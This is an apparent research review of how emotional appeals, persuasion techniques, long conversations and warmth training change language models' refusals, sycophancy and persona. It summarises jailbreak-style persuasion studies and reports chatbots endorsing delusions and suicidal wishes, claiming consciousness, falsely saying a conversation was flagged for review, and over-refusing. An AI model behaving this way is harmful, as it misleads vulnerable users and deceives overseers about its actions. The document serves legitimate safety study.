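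A plausible explanation is that a rewrite changes the user's apparent reason for asking as well as the tone. A frightened person may sound like a potential victim and a curious one like a student, while begging suggests no innocent reason for the request. This would fit the experiments in which editing a model's estimate of the user's intent changed its refusals. Panda and Rai describe their rewrites as having the same meaning as the originals, but they didn't test whether models or human readers inferred the same intent from both.

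Speech allows a cleaner comparison, because an actor or a voice generator can change the emotion without changing the words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) gave several models the same harmful instructions, spoken in the same voice but with different emotions. Some emotions led to far more unsafe behaviour than others, and moderate emotional intensity was often the riskiest.

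*The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly*, by Xun, Jia and colleagues, added emotional language to harmful requests that already carried another attack, and tested them on 12 models that process images. It reports that unsafe answers increased in all 12, and increased further as the emotional language became more intense. In GPT-4o, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 36% with the other attack alone to 52–56%, and in the reasoning model o4-mini it rose from 9% to 13% or 14%.

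### Persuasion without distress

The best-known persuasion experiments on language models contain no appeals to distress, though people often describe persuasion and emotional manipulation as the same thing. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from the psychology of influence on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances and paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone, running 126,000 conversations.

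Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table sorts the principles by the size of the increase.

| Principle | What it relies on | Control | Persuasive | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with earlier behaviour | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The standing of the person asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
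| Scarcity | Limited availability or time | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment, which involves no emotional appeal, had by far the largest effect. Praise had one of the smallest, and the models sometimes noticed it. In one case the reasoning included "The user is trying to butter me up". Unity comes closest to an emotional bond, but it may also work by making the user seem trustworthy. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, because the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording of their prompts.

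Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, published in July 2026, presented the study by Meincke and colleagues as evidence that familiar tactics can defeat a model's protections. That is fair for requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. The researchers chose their six substances from this range, so the 35% baseline is weak evidence of how these models treat harmful requests in general. The judge model also graded answers as no, partial or full compliance, and some of the answers that weren't refusals left out details needed to make them useful.

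Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, compared joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, and found that positive wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic. A model that agrees more readily with a cheerful user may still refuse that user's harmful requests, so a study of sycophancy doesn't show whether positive wording weakens refusals.

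### Why the results differ

A rise of one percentage point from stress and one of 16 points from persuasion look like very different effects, but the starting points were also very different. The odds ratio allows a fairer comparison. If the rate of harmful answers is *p*₀ before a change and *p*₁ after it,

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Stress raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.58% to 2.61%, multiplying the odds of one by 1.67. Persuasion raised the rate from 35.3% to 51.3%, multiplying the odds by 1.93, so the two manipulations were almost equally strong in relative terms. Persuasion produced far more harmful answers because its requests were borderline, and steering also affected borderline requests first. Emotional wording therefore matters most for requests the model was already close to answering, and a frightened user who asks for something flagrantly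 dangerous will nearly always still get a refusal.

The model may also be close to answering when a request already contains an attack, which could explain why emotion added so much in Xun and colleagues' experiment. But emotional rewriting can weaken an attack. JailbreakHub, the third collection that Panda and Rai used, draws on jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The original wording succeeded about 32% of the time on average, but no single rewriting style succeeded more than 13% of the time. The rewriting may have removed whatever made the prompts work.

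Rewriting a request can affect a model's compliance even when the rewrite removes emotion. When Miao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B restate distressed requests in neutral language before answering them, harmful compliance rose from 0.5% to 7.8%. The same requests with a calm opening had produced no harmful compliance. The neutral wording must have made some requests look more acceptable, so any study that rewrites requests around a feeling needs a neutral rewrite for comparison. Miao and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by putting the emotion in a separate opening, but real users rarely keep their feelings in a separate sentence.

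Qwen3-8B withheld more answers to harmless questions in the distress experiment and gave slightly more harmful answers in the stress experiment. These results are compatible if strong emotion makes the model worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Sun and colleagues put the same sentences before both kinds of request but didn't report the results separately. Miao and colleagues reported them separately, but their set of harmful requests was too small to show a change of one or two points. Repeating Miao and colleagues' test with several thousand harmful requests would show whether the two errors occur together.

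Newer models may resist better, but the evidence is thin. In an earlier experiment, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33% to 72%, more than twice the increase in the three newer models. However, the newer models reasoned before answering, and the earlier experiment included an easier request, to insult the user. The stress experiment shows no simple trend, since Gemini 3 Flash responded significantly and the older Phi-4 didn't. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

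### Did the model's persona change?

A user's emotional message can change a model's refusals without changing its character. Most of these experiments can't show whether the character changed, because the researchers varied the wording of the prompt and recorded only the model's answer.

| Study | Whose emotion the text expresses | What the researchers measured besides the answer's safety |
|---|---|---|
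| Miao and colleagues | The user's | Activations linked to refusal, and whether replies acknowledged the user's feelings |
| Sun and colleagues | Implied in the reader, addressed as "you" | Valence and arousal in the activations |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues | A narrator's, in the system prompt | Questionnaire scores for five open models |
| Panda and Rai | The user's | Nothing about the model's emotional state |
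| Xun and colleagues | The user's | Whether the written reasoning was safe |
| Meincke and colleagues | Mostly none | Nothing about the model's emotional state |

Kuznetsov and colleagues came closest to measuring an emotional persona. After giving each open model each story, they calculated the probability it assigned to the possible answers on five psychological questionnaires covering anxiety, depression, stress and resilience. Across 22 versions of the stories, the questionnaire scores correlated with harmful answers at 0.70 or more in absolute value.

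That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The stressful stories scored high on both measures and the others scored low on both, so anything else that set the stressful stories apart, including violence, would also correlate with harmful answers. The evidence would be more convincing if, among the stressful stories alone, those with higher anxiety scores led to more harmful answers. The paper also describes all five correlations as positive, although one questionnaire measures resilience, which should fall as distress rises. Unless the researchers reversed its scoring, the questionnaires were measuring something other than distress.

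A frightening story in the prompt may also make anxious words more probable because they suit the story's narrator. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors tracked the emotions of story characters in much the same way, so high questionnaire scores don't show that the Assistant itself has become anxious.

Miao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can sound warmer without becoming unsafe. After a distressed opening, Qwen acknowledged the user's feelings in 71 of its 128 replies to harmless requests, though 10 of those 71 replies didn't answer the question. It gave substantive help only once when harmful requests had the same kinds of opening, so its sympathy was of almost no use to someone trying to exploit it. In both models' activations, the distress also moved harmless requests slightly towards refusal, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and did not shift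 harmful ones.

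## Long conversations and deployed chatbots

A long, emotional conversation can move a model away from its Assistant persona without anyone asking it to play a role. In one simulation, a model in such a conversation ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. But length doesn't always weaken safety. Over more than 100 rounds of dialogue, models that began in the role of a fictional character gradually dropped the role and refused harmful requests more often. When researchers gave several commercial models the same troubling conversation history, some became less safe and others safer. In most of the real conversations researchers have examined, users came to harm without trying to exploit the model.

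### Which conversations cause drift

*Persona drift* is movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues measured it with the Assistant Axis in the same Gemma, Qwen and Llama models as before. A second model played the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, they invented five users with different backgrounds and gave each user 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated this with three different models as the user, and a person checked that the transcripts read naturally.

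All three models stayed close to the Assistant persona in coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user. The least Assistant-like replies followed messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or experiences, or asked for writing in a particular voice. The models stayed close to the persona when given well-defined tasks, technical questions or requests for practical advice.

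Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before. This suggests that the Assistant persona does not simply weaken a little with each message. The meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

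A simple calculation shows why the second figure is so low. Suppose nothing accumulates, so that the position *p* at turn *t* depends only on the latest message *m* and an unrelated remainder *e*:

$$p_t = f(m_t) + e_t$$

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1}) + e_t - e_{t-1}$$

Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position. If successive messages had nothing in common, it would explain about a third of the variation in the change in position, because the change contains twice as much variation. In practice, one distressed message tends to follow another, so their effects on the change partly cancel. If the effects of successive messages correlate at about 0.56, the share falls to 10%, which matches the observed figure. The data are therefore what we would expect if there were no erosion.

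These results don't rule out erosion, though. The simulated user writes each message in response to the model's last reply, so a model that becomes more intimate may draw out more intimate messages, and drift could build up that way. The analysis also pools all four kinds of conversation, so part of the 53–77% may reflect the difference between coding and therapy conversations. Putting the same message at turn 2 and at turn 14 would be a cleaner test.

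Drift is at least partly reversible. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical information. After the user asked several ordinary questions that called for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

### When the user is distressed

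Lu and colleagues also studied individual conversations in which a simulated user behaved in ways likely to cause trouble. In one, a user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama. The model answered cautiously at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user as its position on the axis slowly fell. Towards the end, the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and said they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed the wish and didn't recognise an emergency.

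Qwen behaved similarly in two other conversations. In one, it promised an isolated user constant companionship and missed a possible reference to suicide. In the other, it assured a user whose family was worried that the user wasn't losing touch with reality.

The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such conversations end badly. They give some evidence that drift contributes to the harm. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while keeping the model's activations within the Assistant's usual range (activation capping), the model gave safer replies and pointed the users towards other people.

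None of this measures refusals. Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant persona led to harmful answers, but they created that distance by assigning roles and didn't test a set of harmful requests at the end of the therapy-like conversations. A model that has become an over-attached confidant may fail a suicidal user badly and still refuse to help with a crime.

### Roles that fade

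If conversation can pull a model out of the Assistant persona, it might also pull a model out of any other role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. They held dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The user interviewed the character in some dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others. At ten points in each dialogue, the team ran a set of tests that included the safe and unsafe requests in XSTest.

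The models gradually fell out of character in both kinds of dialogue, and did so faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Their personality scores and phrasing moved back towards those of the same models without a role. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the models with a role from those without one had fallen by 41%.

The models' safety behaviour changed along with the role. At the start, models in character were more likely than those without a role to answer unsafe requests and to refuse safe ones. As the dialogue went on, they refused more unsafe requests, approaching the rate of models without a role. They also refused more safe requests, but only in the interviews. After 102 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the film character Juno MacGuff refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, whereas without a role it said she lived in Toontown.

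The persona that conversations started with faded in both studies, whether it was the Assistant (Lu and colleagues) or an assigned role (Luz de Araujo and colleagues). Models may be playing whatever character the recent conversation calls for, such as an assistant when the user wants a recipe or a confidant when the user confides. That would explain why coding and writing barely moved Lu and colleagues' models, and why Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters lasted better when the conversation was about them. Both results are harder to explain if long contexts weaken whichever persona comes first.

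Models also seem to drift back towards their trained default, since the characters faded somewhat even in interviews. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the short description that sets up the role, while the default behaviour comes from training and needs no description.

A conversation's content seems to matter more than its length. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, found that a deliberately constructed conversation history could reverse an assigned personality, while unrelated filler text hardly changed it. But length may still have its own effect. *ContextEcho* found drift in some frontier models over coding sessions much longer than Lu and colleagues' conversations, which stopped at 15 turns.

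Roles tend to fade, which makes an emotional persona harder to exploit. If a user sets up a tender or desperate character at the start of a conversation and then turns to ordinary tasks, the model will tend to return to its usual Assistant persona, and its refusals should recover as it does.

### One history, several models

Researchers can isolate the effect of a long history by keeping the user's latest message the same and changing what comes before it. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) did this in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, using a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5.0 Instant and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The chatbot took on the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness. The team then gave this history to five other models as though each had written the chatbot's replies itself. Each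 model answered the same test messages after the full history, after its first 50 turns and after no history, and human raters scored the answers.

GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were riskier overall and tended to get worse with more conversation history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer, and more history led them to intervene more strongly.

This comes close to directly testing whether a model will adopt an emotional persona from a conversation. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no conversation history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full history. The article also reports that GPT-5.2 declined to write Lee's family a letter presenting the simulation as fact, but offered to help with one saying that he was struggling and couldn't cope alone,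 and that Claude urged him to call someone.

Nicholls and colleagues report that the safer models often used the existing relationship to make the intervention easier to accept, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes, rather than simply turning cold. A model can apparently keep its warm manner from earlier in a conversation without keeping the beliefs that came with it.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chatbot transcripts shared by 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages and had newer models write their own reply to each. A judge model then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user.

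| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviours | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational behaviours, such as expressing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic behaviours | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |

The last two columns give the fairer comparison. The researchers chose these stretches because the original replies showed the behaviours, so almost any new replies would score lower, even from the same model. GPT-4o scored much lower when rerun, although it had written most of the original replies. The app may also have supplied instructions or memories that the replay lacked. GPT-5.4 is a large improvement even over the rerun. Other companies' models varied widely. Grok 4.20 without reasoning had the highest rates of both relational behaviour (53.4%) and facilitating harm (11.6%).

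Progress isn't steady within a model family either. Relational behaviour appeared in 13.6% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 but in 27.0% from the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7. Moore and colleagues could read Qwen3.5's reasoning for some of its bad replies, which it often justified as fiction or role-play. In one case it treated the persona as an exception to the Assistant's rules, reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but that within the story the user's love made it "alive".

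In the replay, earlier messages also had an effect of their own. Adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. After allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly, the team estimated that each additional 100 messages raised relational behaviour by about six percentage points and delusional behaviour by about four. This is evidence of gradual erosion, which Lu and colleagues' analysis couldn't provide, though the effect is modest.

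More history made GPT-5.4 worse here, but it had made GPT-5.2 safer in Lee's case. The kind of history may explain the difference. In Lee's conversation, the added turns were the most alarming ones, including the user's belief that he could edit reality, so a careful model had more reason to intervene. Moore and colleagues added older messages from before the worst stretch, which may have been milder and made an intimate tone seem normal. The studies also scored different behaviours, which may also matter. Both explanations are guesses until someone tests both kinds of history on the same model.

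Both methods have weaknesses. Lee is a single invented user. Moore and colleagues' judge model agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, and some of their 18 users contributed far more material than others. In a replay, the user also can't react to the new model's replies, so a good early answer can't change the course of the conversation.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) illustrates a different kind of failure. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user developing psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7, but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot and instead offered itself as a source of support. Claude Haiku 4.5 did both on day 3, which the researchers consider premature. This is equivalent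 to over-refusal, because a person who is only tired and stressed may not come back after being told to see a professional. Each model had only one conversation, so chance could explain some of the differences.

### Developers' own tests

Developers run similar replays. Anthropic tested Claude models by having them continue conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly. The share of appropriate responses was 36% for Claude Opus 4.1, 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 91% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic points out that these figures measure recovery from a bad start. They don't measure how likely Claude is to behave well in a new conversation.

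Figures from ordinary use are rarer. Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in conversations about spirituality. These subjects resemble the ones that moved Lu and colleagues' models furthest from the Assistant persona. However, Anthropic measured flattery and reluctance to disagree, which can occur without a change of persona.

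Most outside tests use the programming interface (API), where models can behave differently than in the app that the public uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two over 56 conversations of 20 turns. Its raters noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious in both. Through the API, GPT-5 consistently corrected the user's false claims but often opened with a short sentence that seemed to validate them. Such a reply could count as agreement in a test that scores tone but as disagreement in one that scores content.

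### A million words with ChatGPT

The most closely documented real case is Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for nearly a month in May 2025. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him, and had urged him to warn government agencies.

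When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so OpenAI already had a way to notice the problem.

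This was a product failure that harmed Brooks. Nothing suggests that he was trying to weaken ChatGPT's safety behaviour, so it wasn't misuse in Vassilev's sense.

A case like this proves that something can happen and provides valuable detail, but it can't show how often it happens. Journalists and researchers hear about the worst conversations, and nobody publishes the ones in which a chatbot talked a user out of a bad idea. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people out of 900 million users. However, some people in any population this large would show such signs, whether or not they used a chatbot.

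The cause is just as uncertain. A person who is becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more, and a chatbot that agrees with everything may make them worse. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used real chat logs to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and decays, but researchers cannot tell from a log how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have yet to establish a causal link. An outsider also cannot tell from Brooks's transcript whether ChatGPT's persona drifted in Lu and colleagues' sense, because measuring that drift requires access to the model's activations.

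Cases also become outdated quickly. Brooks's conversations took place in May 2025, and OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. The replays suggest that its newer models handle such conversations better, but these tests don't cover the leading models of late 2026 or the memory features that let a user's relationship with a chatbot continue across conversations.

### Users who mean harm

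People who set out to misuse a chatbot often don't need to manipulate it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (October 2026) tested ChatGPT with 110 requests for help with surveillance, half of them direct and half with jailbreaks. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 60.0% of the direct requests (33 of 55) and 72.7% of the jailbreak requests (40 of 55), a difference that chance could easily explain. In some replies, ChatGPT announced a refusal and then gave the help anyway. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases would count those replies as safe.

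The choice of model can matter far more than the story a user tells. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) sent six models 1,600 prompts about abuse by an intimate partner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6% and ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1%, while Gemini 3 Flash and three other models refused fewer than 1%. These four models often wrote text that played down the abuse or shifted the blame for it. Changing the type of relationship or how strongly the victim resisted made little difference to them, because they already answered nearly everything.

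Refusing all such requests would fail the people who need protection. Victims of stalking also ask chatbots about trackers and shared accounts, and they often get poor answers. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites an expert review of four models, two of them built for victims of partner violence, in which 60% of the responses on abuse through technology lacked critical safety warnings. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, advises readers to seek human help with spyware and tracking. A chatbot can't identify a victim by a frightened tone, since a stalker can easily write the same way.

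These studies mostly used single requests, so they don't show whether a user could weaken a model's refusals by first building an emotional relationship with it. A proper test would compare a long, intimate conversation with an equally long, neutral one, ending both with the same harmful and harmless requests. *Persistent Personas?* comes closest to this, but it used fictional roles and ordinary questions, and refusals of unsafe requests increased in its dialogues.

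## Warm and emotional personas produced by training

Users don't always have to create an emotional persona, because a developer may already have trained one into the product. When researchers trained five models to be warmer, errors rose by about seven percentage points on average. The models also agreed more with users' false beliefs, but they refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before. Training on fictional characters has reduced refusals much more, especially when the character is a villain. Researchers disagree about whether the errors in warm models come from the warmth or from the retraining.

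### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

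The warm models made more errors on all four tests, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models call the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

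The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly. The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points. The abstract of the final version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports an increase of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions, since no test averaged above 8.6 points.

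Someone who wants a chatbot to endorse a falsehood therefore has a better chance with a warm model. But the warm and original models refused at similar rates on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests. The conspiracy-theory test comes closest to linking the endorsement of falsehoods to a failure to refuse, because it counted a refusal as a correct answer and the warm models still did worse.

The AdvBench result has a narrow scope. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in the training data, as one of six equally common types of conversation, so the models were also trained to refuse warmly. A company that trains on affectionate dialogue without refusals might get a different result. AdvBench also contains few of the borderline requests on which model behaviour was easiest to shift in the steering and persuasion experiments.

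Asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Even so, Qwen's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

### Warmth or retraining?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. This suggests that warmth caused the extra errors, though the two styles may have differed in other ways.

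Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. On the medical, trivia and misconception tests that both teams used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the average loss.

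The controls may have produced different results because different models wrote the replies. GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies in the first study, but the original replies in the second came from whatever version of ChatGPT users had when the collection was made in 2023. Training a newer model to imitate an older one could reduce its accuracy regardless of tone. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models and about ten times as many conversations. They show convincingly that retraining alone can cause losses of this size, but not that it caused the losses in the larger models. Training the larger models on neutral rewrites by GPT-4o would be a fairer test.

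Their results provide even less evidence about agreement with false beliefs. In their sycophancy test, models gave opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after the user had stated a view. The untrained models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time, which left almost no room for warmth to raise the rate.

Shi and colleagues do provide a useful comparison for safety. A judge model assessed the answers to 700 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark.

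| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safe answers | Qwen3-8B: safe answers | DeepSeek-R1: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 93% | 90% |
| Original replies | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Warm replies | 79% | 89% | 86% |
| Tone matched to the subject | 87% | 87% | 92% |

Warm replies made Llama and DeepSeek slightly less safe than the original replies did, and made Qwen slightly safer. Only Llama's five-point gap is too large for sampling error to readily explain. If warmth weakens safety here, the effect is small and depends on the model.

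### Training on first-person reactions

Companion apps often need a character with feelings of its own. Wu, Li and colleagues trained ten open models to react to everyday events, such as a late bus, as a person with a particular belief about themselves would (*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, 2026). The six beliefs formed three opposing pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. Each training set contained about 343 short replies, which almost never named the belief.

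The models learned more than the wording. On a multiple-choice questionnaire about topics the training hadn't covered, such as how a person copes or explains events, they chose the answer matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, "incapable" models were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as "capable" ones to choose "I don't know", which resembles over-refusal.

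When the researchers put the belief in the prompt instead of training it into the model, the effects on behaviour appeared in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Anyone who writes a system prompt could therefore produce most of them.

The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to three of the models, testing each one without extra training, trained on each belief, trained on neutral replies, and prompted with each belief. Refusal rates barely changed, staying between 94% and 100% in every condition. This is surprising, because *Persona Non Grata* found that an anxious persona in the system prompt made one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, much less safe. The results may differ because believing oneself worthless isn't the same as being anxious, and because the two studies scored the answers differently.

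The neutral replies, which served as a control, had a more worrying effect. They contained no strong emotion, but they still taught the model to talk like an ordinary person. In answers to 40 messages from distressed users, this training reduced the share that suggested seeking help by 33 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 23 in Qwen3-8B and 10 in Gemma-4-E4B, though the Gemma result could be chance. This may be because ordinary people are less likely than AI assistants to recommend professional help. The sample is small (33 points is about 13 messages), and GPT-4o rated the answers. But testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests would miss this failure.

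### Seeing which traits have shifted

Ideally, developers would notice such changes before release, including in traits they hadn't thought to test. Chen and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. According to Moskvoretskii and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, then prompt it to suppress that trait, and find the trait's direction by the usual subtraction.

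To see what training has changed, one can run the same prompts through the model before and after training and measure how far the average activation has moved along each vector *v*:

$$\text{shift} = \left(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose training moves the average from (2, 1) to (2.6, 2.8), a change of (0.6, 1.8). If the sycophancy vector is (0.6, 0.8), the shift towards sycophancy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.8. If the impoliteness vector is (0.8, −0.6), the shift towards impoliteness is 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.8 × 0.6 = −0.6. The training made the model more polite, as its developer may have intended, but also more sycophantic.

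Wu and colleagues found that belief training suits this method. Training runs with different random seeds moved the activations in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.98. Adding that direction to an untrained model reproduced 30% to 60% of the shift that training caused in questionnaire answers. However, the method can only reveal traits for which someone has built a vector, and researchers still have to check whether a shift in activations matches a change in behaviour.

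Customers who fine-tune a model can also change its persona far more than they intended. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the training moves the model along an "evil" persona direction because that is easier than learning the narrow habit alone, and subtracting the direction suppresses the behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that three versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports gave misaligned answers to between 8.9% and 17.4% of general questions. The models trained on beliefs about themselves did so at most 0.1% of the time, so a model can apparently learn to write like someone who feels worthless without becoming malicious.

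### Can a warm model disagree and refuse?

Warmth and agreement are hard to separate in the original experiment because the training mixed them. The rewriting instructions in the July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, required GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A model trained on such replies could learn to validate beliefs as well as feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often put warmth ahead of honesty in their own writing, and that human raters may reward warm answers over correct ones.

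A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the idea that training needs to include examples of disagreement. They trained the same three models on two versions of 4,803 examples resembling the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone suited the subject: warm for emotional support, professional for medicine and safety, and firm when users gave opinions that a model might flatter. On tests of honesty under pressure, the models scored 50%, 31% and 68% without this training, 27%, 22% and 55% after all-warm training, and 42%, 51% and 62% after mixed-tone training.

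Those scores seem to conflict with the paper's title, since uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. But in the larger experiment, warm replies left the models more honest on this test than the original replies did. With only 125 questions, some of the differences may also be chance. I wouldn't blame the lower honesty on friendly wording alone, since what the examples show when friendliness and correction conflict seems to matter more.

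Some measures of sycophancy also penalise warmth itself. *FIGS* (2026) gives examples of warm replies that an existing scorer flags as sycophantic but the paper's own judge does not. This problem doesn't affect the main results on warmth training, which are based on counts of factual errors.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, doesn't always make it more likely to agree with users. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective mainly after this stage. Rewarding empathy may increase sycophancy, though. In a single preliminary run by Shi and colleagues, it made a model more empathetic but less honest and slightly more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT personality update because of sycophancy.

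Refusal seems easier to combine with warmth. In the 4,803-example experiment, the all-warm models gave safe answers 87% to 89% of the time and the mixed-tone models 85% to 89%, so a professional tone had no clear advantage. Adding emotional sentences to the requests lowered the rate of safe answers by 1 point in the all-warm Llama and raised it by 4 points in the all-warm DeepSeek. Happy sentences produced the lowest or joint-lowest rate in every version tested, which is a reason to test happy users as well as sad or desperate ones.

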